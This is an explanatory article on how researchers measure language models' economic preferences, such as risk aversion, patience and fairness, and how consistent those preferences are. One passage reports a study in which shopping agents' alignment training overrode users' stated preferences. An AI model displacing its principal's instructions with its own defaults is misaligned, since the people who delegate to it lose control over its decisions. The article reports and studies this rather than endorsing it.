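# The Economic and Strategic Tilts of Large Language Models

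## What does it mean for a language model to have an economic disposition?

A large language model, or model, is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer requests. People ask models how to invest their savings, and firms have begun to let models make some decisions for them. Much of this work requires choosing between things of value, such as a higher return or a safer one, money now or money later, and a larger share or an even split. The prompt, meaning the text a user gives the model, often leaves that choice open. When it does, the model's answers tend to lean one way over many repetitions. This lean is called a tilt, and a model's economic disposition is the collection of its tilts in such choices.

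*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a choice between two portfolios to introduce an experiment on twelve models. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average. If returns follow a bell curve, A returns between −5% and 15% in about two years out of three, and B between −8% and 32%. The paper's estimates imply that a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the twelve models, would answer B about 82 times if asked a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation.

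Neither portfolio is the correct answer, because, as Buchanan and Foster put it, preference rather than analysis settles a tradeoff between conflicting ends. A lean toward either one is therefore not a mistake like a wrong sum. A model can also reason well and still have no stable lean, so experiments are needed to find out whether it has one.

A model can have an economic tilt without wishes or feelings, just as a loaded die lands on six more often than a fair one without wanting to. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that models are not sentient and want nothing, but that their training instils tendencies that resemble preferences. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) offer a related account, in which a model in conversation plays whatever character the prompt specifies, and much of its apparent pursuit of goals comes from the role.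 *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) takes up this account. Both accounts are compatible with a measurable tilt, but the role-play account gives a reason to expect the tilt to change when the prompt changes the role.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model holds no written opinion about risk that it could look up. It breaks the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. This score is the logit. A fixed rule turns the logits into probabilities, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If u_i is the logit of token i, the rule is

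P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. When the model must reply with a single letter, A or B, nearly everything depends on the gap between two logits. Suppose the logit for B exceeds the logit for A by 1.5. At a temperature of 1 the model answers B about 82% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure rises to 95%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 68%. At zero the model answers B every time. The temperature changes how reliably the lean shows itself and leaves its direction alone.

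Buchanan and Foster prove that the formula is identical to a model of human choice that Daniel McFadden published in 1972, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is highest. The logits take the place of utility, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. Researchers must infer a person's utilities from their choices, but they can inspect the logits of some models directly. The identity holds exactly only for a one-token answer given without intermediate reasoning. All twelve models in the experiment answered that way, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same tilt persists when a model deliberates at length.

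The logits come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In alignment training, developers push it towards being helpful, honest and harmless. They often do this by having people rate the model's answers, fitting a second program to predict those ratings, and adjusting the model until its answers score well. Cook and colleagues point out that developers deliberately reward some tendencies, such as caution and politeness, while the model picks up others from the pre-training text without anyone intending it. A model's attitude to risk could arise either way.

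### The economic terms

Expected value is the average payoff over many repetitions. For example, a coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of $50. The 5% and 12% returns in the portfolio question are expected values.

Risk aversion means accepting a lower average in exchange for less uncertainty, as when someone takes a sure $45 over that coin toss. The term is easy to misread. A risk-averse investor does not always pick the safer option; she demands to be paid for bearing risk, and sometimes the pay is good enough. Buchanan and Foster write the value of a portfolio as

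V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation (both in percentage points) and β the degree of risk aversion. Portfolio A is then worth 5 − 125β and portfolio B is worth 12 − 544β, so that A wins only if β is larger than 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models had a positive β, and on that basis Buchanan and Foster call every one of them risk averse. But the largest estimate, for the small Ministral 3 model from the French company Mistral AI, was only 0.011. By their own formula, then, all twelve risk-averse models lean towards the riskier portfolio in the opening question.

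The discount rate is the rate at which a reward loses value as it moves further into the future. A person who values $100 today and $110 in a year equally has a discount rate of 10% a year, and a more patient person has a lower rate.

Inequality aversion means giving up money to avoid an unequal division, for example by choosing $45 for each of two people over $60 for oneself and $20 for the other. Cook and colleagues use a standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which starts with a player's own share and subtracts one penalty for being ahead of the other player and another for being behind. If the penalty for being ahead is 0.6 times the lead, keeping a whole pot of $1 is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and splitting it evenly is worth 0.5, so the player shares. If the penalty is less than 0.5 times the lead, the player keeps everything.

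Revealed preference connects the other terms to behaviour. An agent's revealed preferences are the values we infer from its choices by assuming it chose the best option available. For example, a shopper who regularly pays a dollar more for pears than for apples shows that pears are worth at least a dollar more to her. This inference doesn't require access to anyone's mind, so it can also be applied to a program. But the choices must be consistent, since no set of values can explain why someone picks apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples.

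### Simulating people, advising them and deciding for them

A growing body of research uses language models as stand-ins for people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026; first draft 2023) calls such a model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the imaginary, perfectly rational person long used in economics. Economists assign *Homo economicus* money, information and preferences, then deduce how it would behave. With *Homo silicus*, researchers supply the same things in a prompt and run the model to see what it does. The argument for trusting the results is that the training text contains many records of people bargaining, shopping and weighing job offers, as well as most published social science.

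One of the five experiments by Horton and colleagues repeats a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 a political identity in the prompt, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. With left-leaning identities, GPT-4 always rated the increase to $20 unfair, and its ratings were more lenient with identities further to the right.

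Things went less well when the prompt supplied no identity. In games in which one player chooses between two divisions of money, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model all answered quite differently from the human subjects. They also differed from one another: Llama's choices looked more selfish, while the other three favoured the largest total. Horton and colleagues then told the models to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, and mixed these characters in the proportions that best matched the human choices. On a fresh set of games the mixture cut the mean squared error against human behaviour from 0.182 to 0.094. They conclude that researchers should not simulate people with models as they come. (Horton is an adviser to Anthropic, and all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the simulation code.)

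A model may only be repeating studies from its training data. Horton and colleagues tested this by changing the goods and the occasion in the shovel question, asking GPT-4 to write versions designed to overturn the result, and translating the question into ten languages. The left-to-right political ordering held in the rewritten versions but blurred in translation, where "liberal" answers were slightly more lenient than "conservative" ones. So the pattern is more than a memorised answer to one question, but it varies by language.

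In 2023, Gui and Toubia raised a harder objection, that changing one detail of a prompt may lead the model to fill in other details differently. The hiring experiment that Horton and colleagues ran on 43 models supports this. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt gave no typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. Horton and colleagues reply that human subjects fill in missing details too, which seems a fair defence of using models to simulate people. But anyone interested in the model itself should study the details it fills in.

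Simulation is judged by a different standard from the other uses of language models. A researcher who simulates people wants to replace the model's own tilt with someone else's, and she checks the result against data on real people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), which tests a cheaper class of programs for the same job, likewise treats models as imperfect approximations of humans. An investor who asks for advice doesn't need the model to match real people. If a model is more patient than the average student in a laboratory, it is a poor simulation of that student, but it may be a good adviser to someone saving for retirement. Studies often mix the question of whether a model behaves like people with the question of whether it gives good advice. Simulation studies still supply useful evidence about tilts, mostly in the control runs where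 the prompt assigns no character.

When a model advises a person, its tilt affects the outcome only through her decision. She may ignore the advice or ask for a second opinion, and the share of the tilt that survives into her decision is the pass-through. When a model decides on her behalf, her instructions are the only check on its tilt, and they are rarely enough. Buchanan and Foster stress that a principal, the economist's word for the person who delegates, cannot write down her preferences for every case that will come up. The model's default fills in whatever she left out, and may sometimes displace what she did say. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson on shopping agents, in which stronger adherence to earlier alignment training could override the user's immediate preference.

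A tilt measured in one of these roles need not hold in another. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a game in which one player divides a pot of money and the other must accept the division. In one version the model advised the player dividing the money, and in others it played that role itself. As advisers, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot. When the prompt described the game from outside and then assigned them the player's role, they offered about 44%. Microsoft's Phi 4 stayed near half in both roles, and Google's Gemma 3 stayed at zero. For Mistral and Llama, one could learn almost nothing about the advice a client would get by measuring how fairly they play the game.

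A model's tilt can affect an economy only if four conditions hold. First, the tilt has to exist, meaning that it persists when someone reorders the options or rewords the question, which takes some care to measure. Second, it has to survive prompting, because users add context. An investor who mentions that she retires next year leaves less for the model's default to decide. Third, someone has to act on it, such as a saver who buys the portfolio the model recommends or a manager who asks whether to compete on price or quality and follows the reply. Fourth, many firms have to share it. One investor's choice has little effect on anyone else, but if thousands of funds delegate the same choice to the same model, they all want the same assets at once and the price moves. Buchanan and Foster found that risk aversion differed by a factor of nearly four across their twelve models, enough to change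 which portfolio a model picks from the same menu. How closely firms would move together therefore depends on how many different models they use as well as how strongly each one leans.

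## How are a model's economic preferences measured?

Researchers measure a model's tilts much as experimental economists measure a person's preferences, by offering a series of choices and inferring preferences from the answers. Each question is a short menu from which the model must pick one option, often by replying with a single letter. The researchers present the same menu many times, each time in a fresh session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and count how often the model picks each option. They then repeat this with different numbers in the menu.

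They have to change the numbers because one menu reveals very little. If a model picks the riskier 12% portfolio over the 5% one, the formula for V shows only that its risk aversion β is below 0.017. The same model could then be offered a choice between 10% with a standard deviation of 20% and 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. Here the riskier portfolio is worth taking only if β is below 0.0016. A model that takes the riskier portfolio on the first menu and the safer one on the second must have a β between 0.0016 and 0.017, and further menus narrow the range.

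Buchanan and Foster built their menus from 170 portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. To estimate β, they left out every pair in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, since anyone who likes return and dislikes risk would choose it. From the rest, they selected pairs in which differences in return and risk varied as independently as possible. If extra risk always came with the same amount of extra return, no one could tell a model that cares little about risk from one that cares a lot about return.

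### From logits to a degree of risk aversion

Computer scientists call the rule that turns logits into probabilities softmax. The proof that it matches McFadden's model of human choice, which economists call the random utility model, takes only a few steps. Give each token i a total score

U_i = u_i + τε_i

where u_i is its logit, τ the temperature and ε_i a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose the program outputs the token with the highest total. For a given value of ε_i, token i beats a rival j whenever ε_j is less than (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε_i, and the Gumbel formula gives the chance of that. The draws are independent, so the chance of beating every rival is the product of these chances. Averaging over all possible values of ε_i, with the substitution t = exp(−ε_i), leaves

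P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)

and 1/K is the softmax rule written another way.

To get from logits to β, Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit for an option equals κV plus a constant that all options on the menu share. The number κ says how many logit points one unit of value is worth. Subtracting the logit for B from the logit for A removes the constant:

u_A − u_B = κ(μ_A − μ_B) − κβ(R_A − R_B), with R = σ² + μ²

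The researcher chose the returns and risks, so only κ and β are unknown. A regression across many menus gives one slope for return (κ) and one for risk (−κβ). Dividing the risk slope by the return slope and reversing the sign gives β. Anything that scales all the logits equally, such as the temperature, cancels out of this ratio. The estimates can also be used to predict choices. For GPT-4o, κ is 0.381 and β is 0.007, so on the 5%-or-12% menu the riskier portfolio leads by 0.381 × (7 − 0.007 × 419), or about 1.5 logit points, which means the model chooses it 82 times in a hundred.

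For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the two logits directly, so they needed only one run per menu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the internal computation of their models, so for five of these models Buchanan and Foster asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 1. They then counted the answers and searched for the values of κ and β that made those counts most probable. If a model would choose one option 82% of the time, its share in 20 answers will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so the estimate depends on pooling hundreds of menus. Other things equal, a menu that a model answers the same way 99 times in 100 provides about one twenty-fifth as much information as one it splits evenly.

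Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to have β values of 0.0045 and 0.0001. On new menus, the estimator returned 0.00456 and 0.000087. Both estimates are close, but they differ from their targets by more than three reported standard errors, which contradicts the paper's statement that the targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The test shows that the method can recover a preference that follows the quadratic formula, but it cannot show that a model without this training makes choices that follow it.

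### Removing the pull of position

Models often favour an option because of its place in the list or its letter, which researchers call position bias. Buchanan and Foster therefore present every menu twice and swap the two portfolios between the labels the second time.

Suppose the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 1.2 in the original layout and by 0.4 after the two portfolios swap positions. Let p be the model's preference for the portfolio that began as A, and b the advantage of being in the A position. In the original layout the two add together, so p + b = 1.2. After the swap the preference counts against A, so −p + b = 0.4. Half the difference between the two readings gives the preference, p = 0.4, and half their sum gives the position effect, b = 0.8, which is twice as large. At a temperature of 1, a researcher who ran only the original layout would see the model choose the portfolio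 77% of the time, whereas the preference alone would produce 60%.

The option labeled A always comes first, so this procedure cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the letter matters little.

Position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models picked the same slot in both layouts, choosing by position regardless of content. This never happened in 1,260 pairs of layouts where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs built to be almost equally attractive.

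The correction assumes that the position effect is the same in both layouts of a menu, but the effect can differ between menus. Qwen 3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured the A position on the selected menus (+0.30) and the B position on randomly drawn ones (−0.97), yet its β was 0.0031 on both sets. The closed models get a weaker correction, a single constant for the average advantage of A across all menus. If their position bias varies from menu to menu as Qwen's does, the constant will not remove all of it.

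### The litmus test and its three scores

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) use what they call litmus tests, which are small decision tasks with two conflicting goals. The method needs neither logits nor a utility formula. The litmus score measures where the model falls between the two goals, the reliability score measures how consistently it stays there, and the competency score measures how well it performs the same or a very similar task when given one clear goal. The researchers tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on patience and on efficiency versus equality, and ran a smaller test of collusion in pricing.

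The patience test shows how the scores work. Fish and colleagues ask the model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. For a delay of one year, the larger sum runs from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They ask each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them. A consistent chooser with an interest rate of 5% would take the $100 over any later sum up to $105 and wait for $106 or more. Fish and colleagues work out this pattern for each rate from 0% to 20%, in steps of a tenth of a point, and the litmus score is the rate whose pattern is closest to the model's actual answers.

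The reliability score is 1 minus the remaining distance. Suppose a model always refuses $104 or less, accepts $105 in 10% of trials and $106 in 80%, and always accepts $107 or more. It departs from the ideal pattern by 0.1 at $105 and 0.2 at $106, so the average distance over the 20 amounts is 0.015 and the reliability is 0.985. Fish and colleagues count 0.80 and above as high, but a program that tossed a coin at every amount would still score 0.5, so this standard is less demanding than it sounds.

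The competency test gives the model an annual interest rate that the user wants its decisions to follow, then asks about the sums closest to the point where the answer should change. The score is the share of correct answers. A model that fails this test cannot do the arithmetic, so its answers to the open question may reflect mistakes more than any time preference.

In the test of efficiency against equality, a model assigns tasks to workers over 30 rounds, with instructions to raise revenue and to keep pay equal. The litmus score runs from 0 for equal pay to 1 for maximum revenue, and reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of that score across runs. An average score alone can mislead, as Claude Opus 4.1 shows. Its competency was 0.97, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its reliability was only 0.65.

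Reversing the order of the options in half the trials is a cruder way to handle position bias than measuring it. If a model has a preference of 0.4 logit points and a position effect of 3, it will choose the favoured option 97% of the time in one order and 7% in the other, and the average of 52% looks like indifference. The amount at which the model switches does not change, so the litmus score is unaffected, but the bias lowers measured reliability.

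### Wording and reasoning

A more serious threat is that a tilt may belong to the prompt and not to the model. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding a user's name to the patience question, with 36 names and six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the scores, and the name had no significant effect. But a name is a gentle change. Buchanan and Foster rewrote the whole question for the open models, once as a compact table and once in neutral synonyms. They also asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimates of β for those four were:

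| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral synonyms | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Every estimate is positive, but the size of the tilt often changes with the wording. Llama falls from second place to last when the question is presented as a table. Fish and colleagues advise readers to treat litmus scores mainly as rankings of models, but for small models like these, even the ranking depends on the wording. Estimates for the larger Gemma 4 31B varied less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across the three wordings. It seems that studies should at least report the spread over several wordings, as Buchanan and Foster do in their appendix.

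Reasoning increased position bias in the four small models. The effect grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logit points in Llama and reversed direction in Qwen. Reasoning also made the logits larger in general, but the position effect grew in all four models even relative to κ. Cook and colleagues found that asking for a justification had a much smaller effect in their game of dividing money. It shifted the share offered by at most about six percentage points, compared with 43 for a change of role in the same model. Neither result shows how reasoning affects models trained to deliberate at length, which Buchanan and Foster left out of their sample. Fish and colleagues included such models and asked for reasons with every choice in the patience test, so their scores describe reasoned answers, while Buchanan and Foster's main estimates describe immediate ones. Which kind of answer to measure depends on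 whether the model will reply directly or be asked to think a decision through.

### Imaginary money and familiar experiments

Economists usually pay participants in an experiment according to their choices, because people may answer differently when nothing is at stake. Models can't be paid this way. Cook and colleagues varied the size of the pot and found practically no effect on how the models divided it. This is weak evidence that real stakes would not matter, because every pot was imaginary. Fish and colleagues ask the model to choose for a user, which resembles how people delegate decisions, but none of these experiments gave a model control of real money.

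Models' training data also includes text about the experiments. Cook and colleagues found references to game theory and behavioural economics in the models' reasoning. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified offering 40% of a pot by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That finding comes from the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the game Phi 4 was playing, it would have kept the whole pot after a refusal, so it didn't need its offer to be accepted. It had apparently confused the game with the ultimatum game.

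Researchers can disguise an experiment to make it harder for a model to recognize. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of rules for simulating societies with models, recommends hiding the hypothesis, design and evaluation criteria from the model and checking whether it can guess them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) sets out a way to measure how much recognition affects results. The method compares prompts that name a classic psychology experiment with prompts that present the same task as routine work. It also compares textbook material with invented material of the same structure, such as made-up commodities in place of general-knowledge quantities. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment or uses the textbook material, the model is probably reciting it.

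In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), Gui and Toubia worry that changing one detail in a prompt also changes how a model fills in the missing ones. For example, a model offered $100 now or $120 in a year might take the $100 because such a generous offer suggests an unreliable payer, and the researcher would record this as impatience. Adding detail about the payer would prevent this, but Gui and Toubia found that models then give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, which they call focalism. They propose telling the model what the experiment varies, such as that the researchers drew the later sum at random, and combining this with fine-tuning.

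This argument is good for simulation but less persuasive for tilts. A saver who asks a model for advice doesn't tell it that the sums were drawn at random, and the model's tendency to treat a generous offer as suspect affects the advice she gets. It would be better to measure tilts without telling the model how the sums were chosen, in settings that don't resemble a textbook, and to run a second version that does tell it. The gap between the two results would estimate how much of the apparent impatience comes from suspicion.

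## Are language models consistent and rational choosers?

The estimates of β in the previous section assume that a model's choices follow some stable set of values. Economists call such choices rational. In everyday speech, being rational also means avoiding errors of judgement, such as expecting a coin to land heads because it has just landed tails five times. A chooser can have one quality without the other. A gambler who makes this error may still bet consistently on the mistaken belief, while a statistician who judges probabilities correctly may pick a different holiday when the same options are listed in a different order.

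### Testing consistency with budgets

In the classic test of consistency, a researcher gives someone a budget and a set of prices, records what she buys, and then changes the prices. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on two goods. When the first good costs $1 and the second costs $2, the agent buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, spending the full $10. When the prices swap, the agent buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second, again spending $10.

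These two purchases contradict each other. At the original prices, the second bundle would have cost 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8. The agent could have bought it and kept $2, so choosing the first bundle shows that it prefers the first. At the swapped prices, the first bundle would have cost 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8, so choosing the second bundle shows that it prefers the second. No stable set of values can explain both choices if the agent would always like more of at least one good.

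The efficiency index, which goes back to the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how serious such contradictions are. The researcher reduces the agent's budget hypothetically and checks whether the contradiction remains. With 90% of the budget, or $9, the agent still passed up a better bundle that cost only $8. With 80%, or $8, the better bundle would have used the whole budget and saved nothing, so the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest such fraction, here 0.8, which means that the agent wasted up to 20% of its money by its own standards. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

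A score of 1 means only that the test found no contradictions among the agent's choices. An agent that always spends half its money on each good gets a 1, and so does one that spends everything on whichever good is listed first. The test can find a contradiction only if prices change enough that the agent could have afforded each bundle when it chose another.

Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the economic rationality of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model was more rational than human participants in several kinds of individual decision, and its choices varied less. That model is now several generations old, and a simple spending rule would also produce consistent choices with little variety. More recent experiments test the rules of consistent choice one by one, which shows where models violate them.

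### Six rules on one portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster tested their twelve models on six such rules, using the same kind of portfolio menu. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What the test checks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with a letter on the menu | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 (Gemma 4 31B and two others) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
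| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model's preference passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A useless third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

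Every model ranked the plainly better portfolio first in every comparison, and the seven open-weight models did so under all three wordings of the question. Dominance, the rule that a plainly better option should be preferred, is the easiest rule to satisfy, but a model that failed it would be unusable as a financial adviser.

Transitivity matters because a trader can exploit an agent with circular preferences. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until its money runs out. The transitivity test counts only sets of three portfolios where the first two comparisons form a chain, so a program that tossed a coin for every pair would score 0.5. Four of the twelve models scored a perfect 1.000. Buchanan and Foster's discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but their table shows 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which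 means that about one chain in seven closed into a circle. They had to estimate Haiku's preferences from 25 answers per question, so some of these circles may come from sampling error in comparisons between portfolios that the model values almost equally.

Most models failed the reflexivity test badly, putting nearly all the probability on one slot when both options were the same portfolio. Sampling error explains little of this. A model with no position bias, asked 20 times about each pair, would still score about 0.82, because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly in half, but GPT-4o scored 0.009. Buchanan and Foster argue that the failure has no economic consequence, since the client gets the same portfolio either way. This is true of identical portfolios, but position also decided some of the choices that involved a real trade-off, so the bias does affect what clients get.

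### What a useless third option does

The test of irrelevant alternatives adds a portfolio C that is worse than both A and B on return and on risk. Nobody should choose C, and its presence shouldn't change how A compares with B. The score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds of A against B. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of 3. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 implies an average change of at least a factor of 15, while the 0.920 of Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

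Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability affects choices only when two options are nearly equal. On the opening menu of 5% or 12% returns, their estimates put Gemma 4's preference for the riskier portfolio at about 7.6 logit points. A typical change for this model, 2.7 points, would still leave it choosing the riskier portfolio more than 99% of the time, even if the change favoured the safer one. Gemma 2 9B prefers the riskier portfolio by only 0.9 points, so its typical change of 1.6 points towards the safer one would cut its share of riskier choices from about 72% to 33%. The conclusion therefore seems right for models with strong preferences, but for a model with weak preferences, "nearly equal" covers many ordinary choices, including this one.

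The independence scores are also a poor way to rank models. They depend on κ, which converts value into logit points, so a model that expresses its preferences more sharply gets a lower score for the same change in value. Among the seven open models, the order by κ is the reverse of the order by independence score, with only Gemma 2 out of place. If we divide each typical change by the model's κ, the useless option moves Gemma 4's comparison of A and B by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of annual return, and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 4.2. This conversion is rough because each score averages over many menus, but it reverses the order of the worst and best models in the table.

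A training experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk aversion but different values of κ. The independence score was 0.95 when κ was 1, 0.86 when it was 2 and 0.50 when it was 4. They instead attribute the differences between models mainly to position bias, and write that the reflexivity and independence scores are strongly correlated. But the correlation is only about 0.24 across the twelve models in their table. Ministral 3 8B, for example, scored 0.088 on reflexivity and 0.824 on independence.

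Anyone who can add options to a menu can change how often a model recommends the existing ones, a technique marketers have long used on people. For example, a broker who lists an obviously bad fund next to two reasonable ones can change how often the model recommends each of the reasonable ones to an adviser's client.

### Known errors of judgement

Bini and colleagues gave twelve language models sixteen questions that psychologists had used to demonstrate human errors. The models were released between 2022 and 2024 and included a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and a predecessor from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked each question 100 times and classified each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or other.

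Six of the questions concern preferences. One, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, presents two separate cases. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a coin toss for another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss that costs you either $1,000 or nothing. In both cases, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the coin toss leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first case and the coin toss in the second.

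The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as judgments of probability, and have answers that logic or statistics can settle. One tests for the gambler's fallacy about coins. Another tests whether someone estimating the chance that a person is an engineer considers how many engineers are in the group.

The table shows the number of questions on which each of the four large models gave rational or human-like answers clearly more than half the time.

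| Model | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Newer and larger models answered rationally more often on questions about beliefs but less often on questions about preferences. Compared with their predecessors, the large models were 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally about beliefs and 23 points less likely to do so about preferences. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, they were 24 points more likely to answer rationally about beliefs and 33 points less likely to do so about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

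Bini and colleagues conjecture that alignment training teaches large models the preferences of the people who rate their answers, while more data and computing power help them find the correct answers about beliefs. They tested neither conjecture. Memorization could also produce this pattern, because the questions are famous. Textbooks that discuss the belief questions give the correct answer, but for the preference questions they mostly report what people choose, and a larger model may remember more of both.

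The statistics also rest on less evidence than the number of answers suggests. For the four large models, the share of rational answers to a preference question is exactly 0% or 100% in three quarters of cases, so asking 100 times adds little to asking once. The contrast in preferences therefore rests on six questions. The label "rational" also requires more than consistency. A model that took the coin toss in both versions of Kahneman and Tversky's question would be consistent about final wealth, but Bini and colleagues would count its answer as "other" because their rational chooser is also averse to risk.

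They also ran two tasks that are less like textbook psychology questions. In the first, six models saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. Each value equalled a fixed fraction of the previous value plus random noise. Human forecasters typically overestimate this fraction and expect a high value to be followed by more high values. The small models made the same mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost correctly. But these three models overestimated the fraction when forecasting five steps ahead, and also when forecasting the next value if the prompt gave them the exact formula. This information had made no difference to people in the original study.

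In the second task, the models saw a chart of a stock's price and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in it. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of the chart show gains, but most of the smaller models invested less. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models' decisions were more human-like, because eye-catching gains had a more positive effect on their investment than on the smaller models'. But when we add the coefficients for the larger models, the effect is clearly positive in only one of the six regressions, and near zero or still negative in the others. So the larger models mostly don't do the opposite of people, but only one shows much sign of the human tendency.

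### Asking a model to be rational

Asking a model to decide rationally is an easy way to make its answers slightly more rational. Bini and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory in which a chooser weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and made no clear difference on belief questions.

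On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues compared the single sentence with two longer prompts. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility produced no improvement. Adding a summary of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky had found, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points. The summary may have reminded the models of the human answers, which would be another sign that the models draw on memory.

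The answer format may explain why instructions had so little effect. The models had to give their choice first, then a confidence level, a short explanation and a label for their reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Models generate text in order, so an explanation that follows the choice can't influence it. This order also weakens the evidence for the mechanism that Bini and colleagues propose. They find that the rational-investor sentence made models more likely to label their reasoning as analytical, and that its effect on preference answers disappears after controlling for the label and the confidence level, both of which the models wrote after choosing.

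### Benchmarks and reasoning modes

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine many such tests into a single benchmark that covers psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour. They tested commercial models such as GPT-4o and open ones such as Llama 2. They found that the models were highly rational overall, that larger models were more rational, and that models did better on realistic scenarios than on abstract ones.

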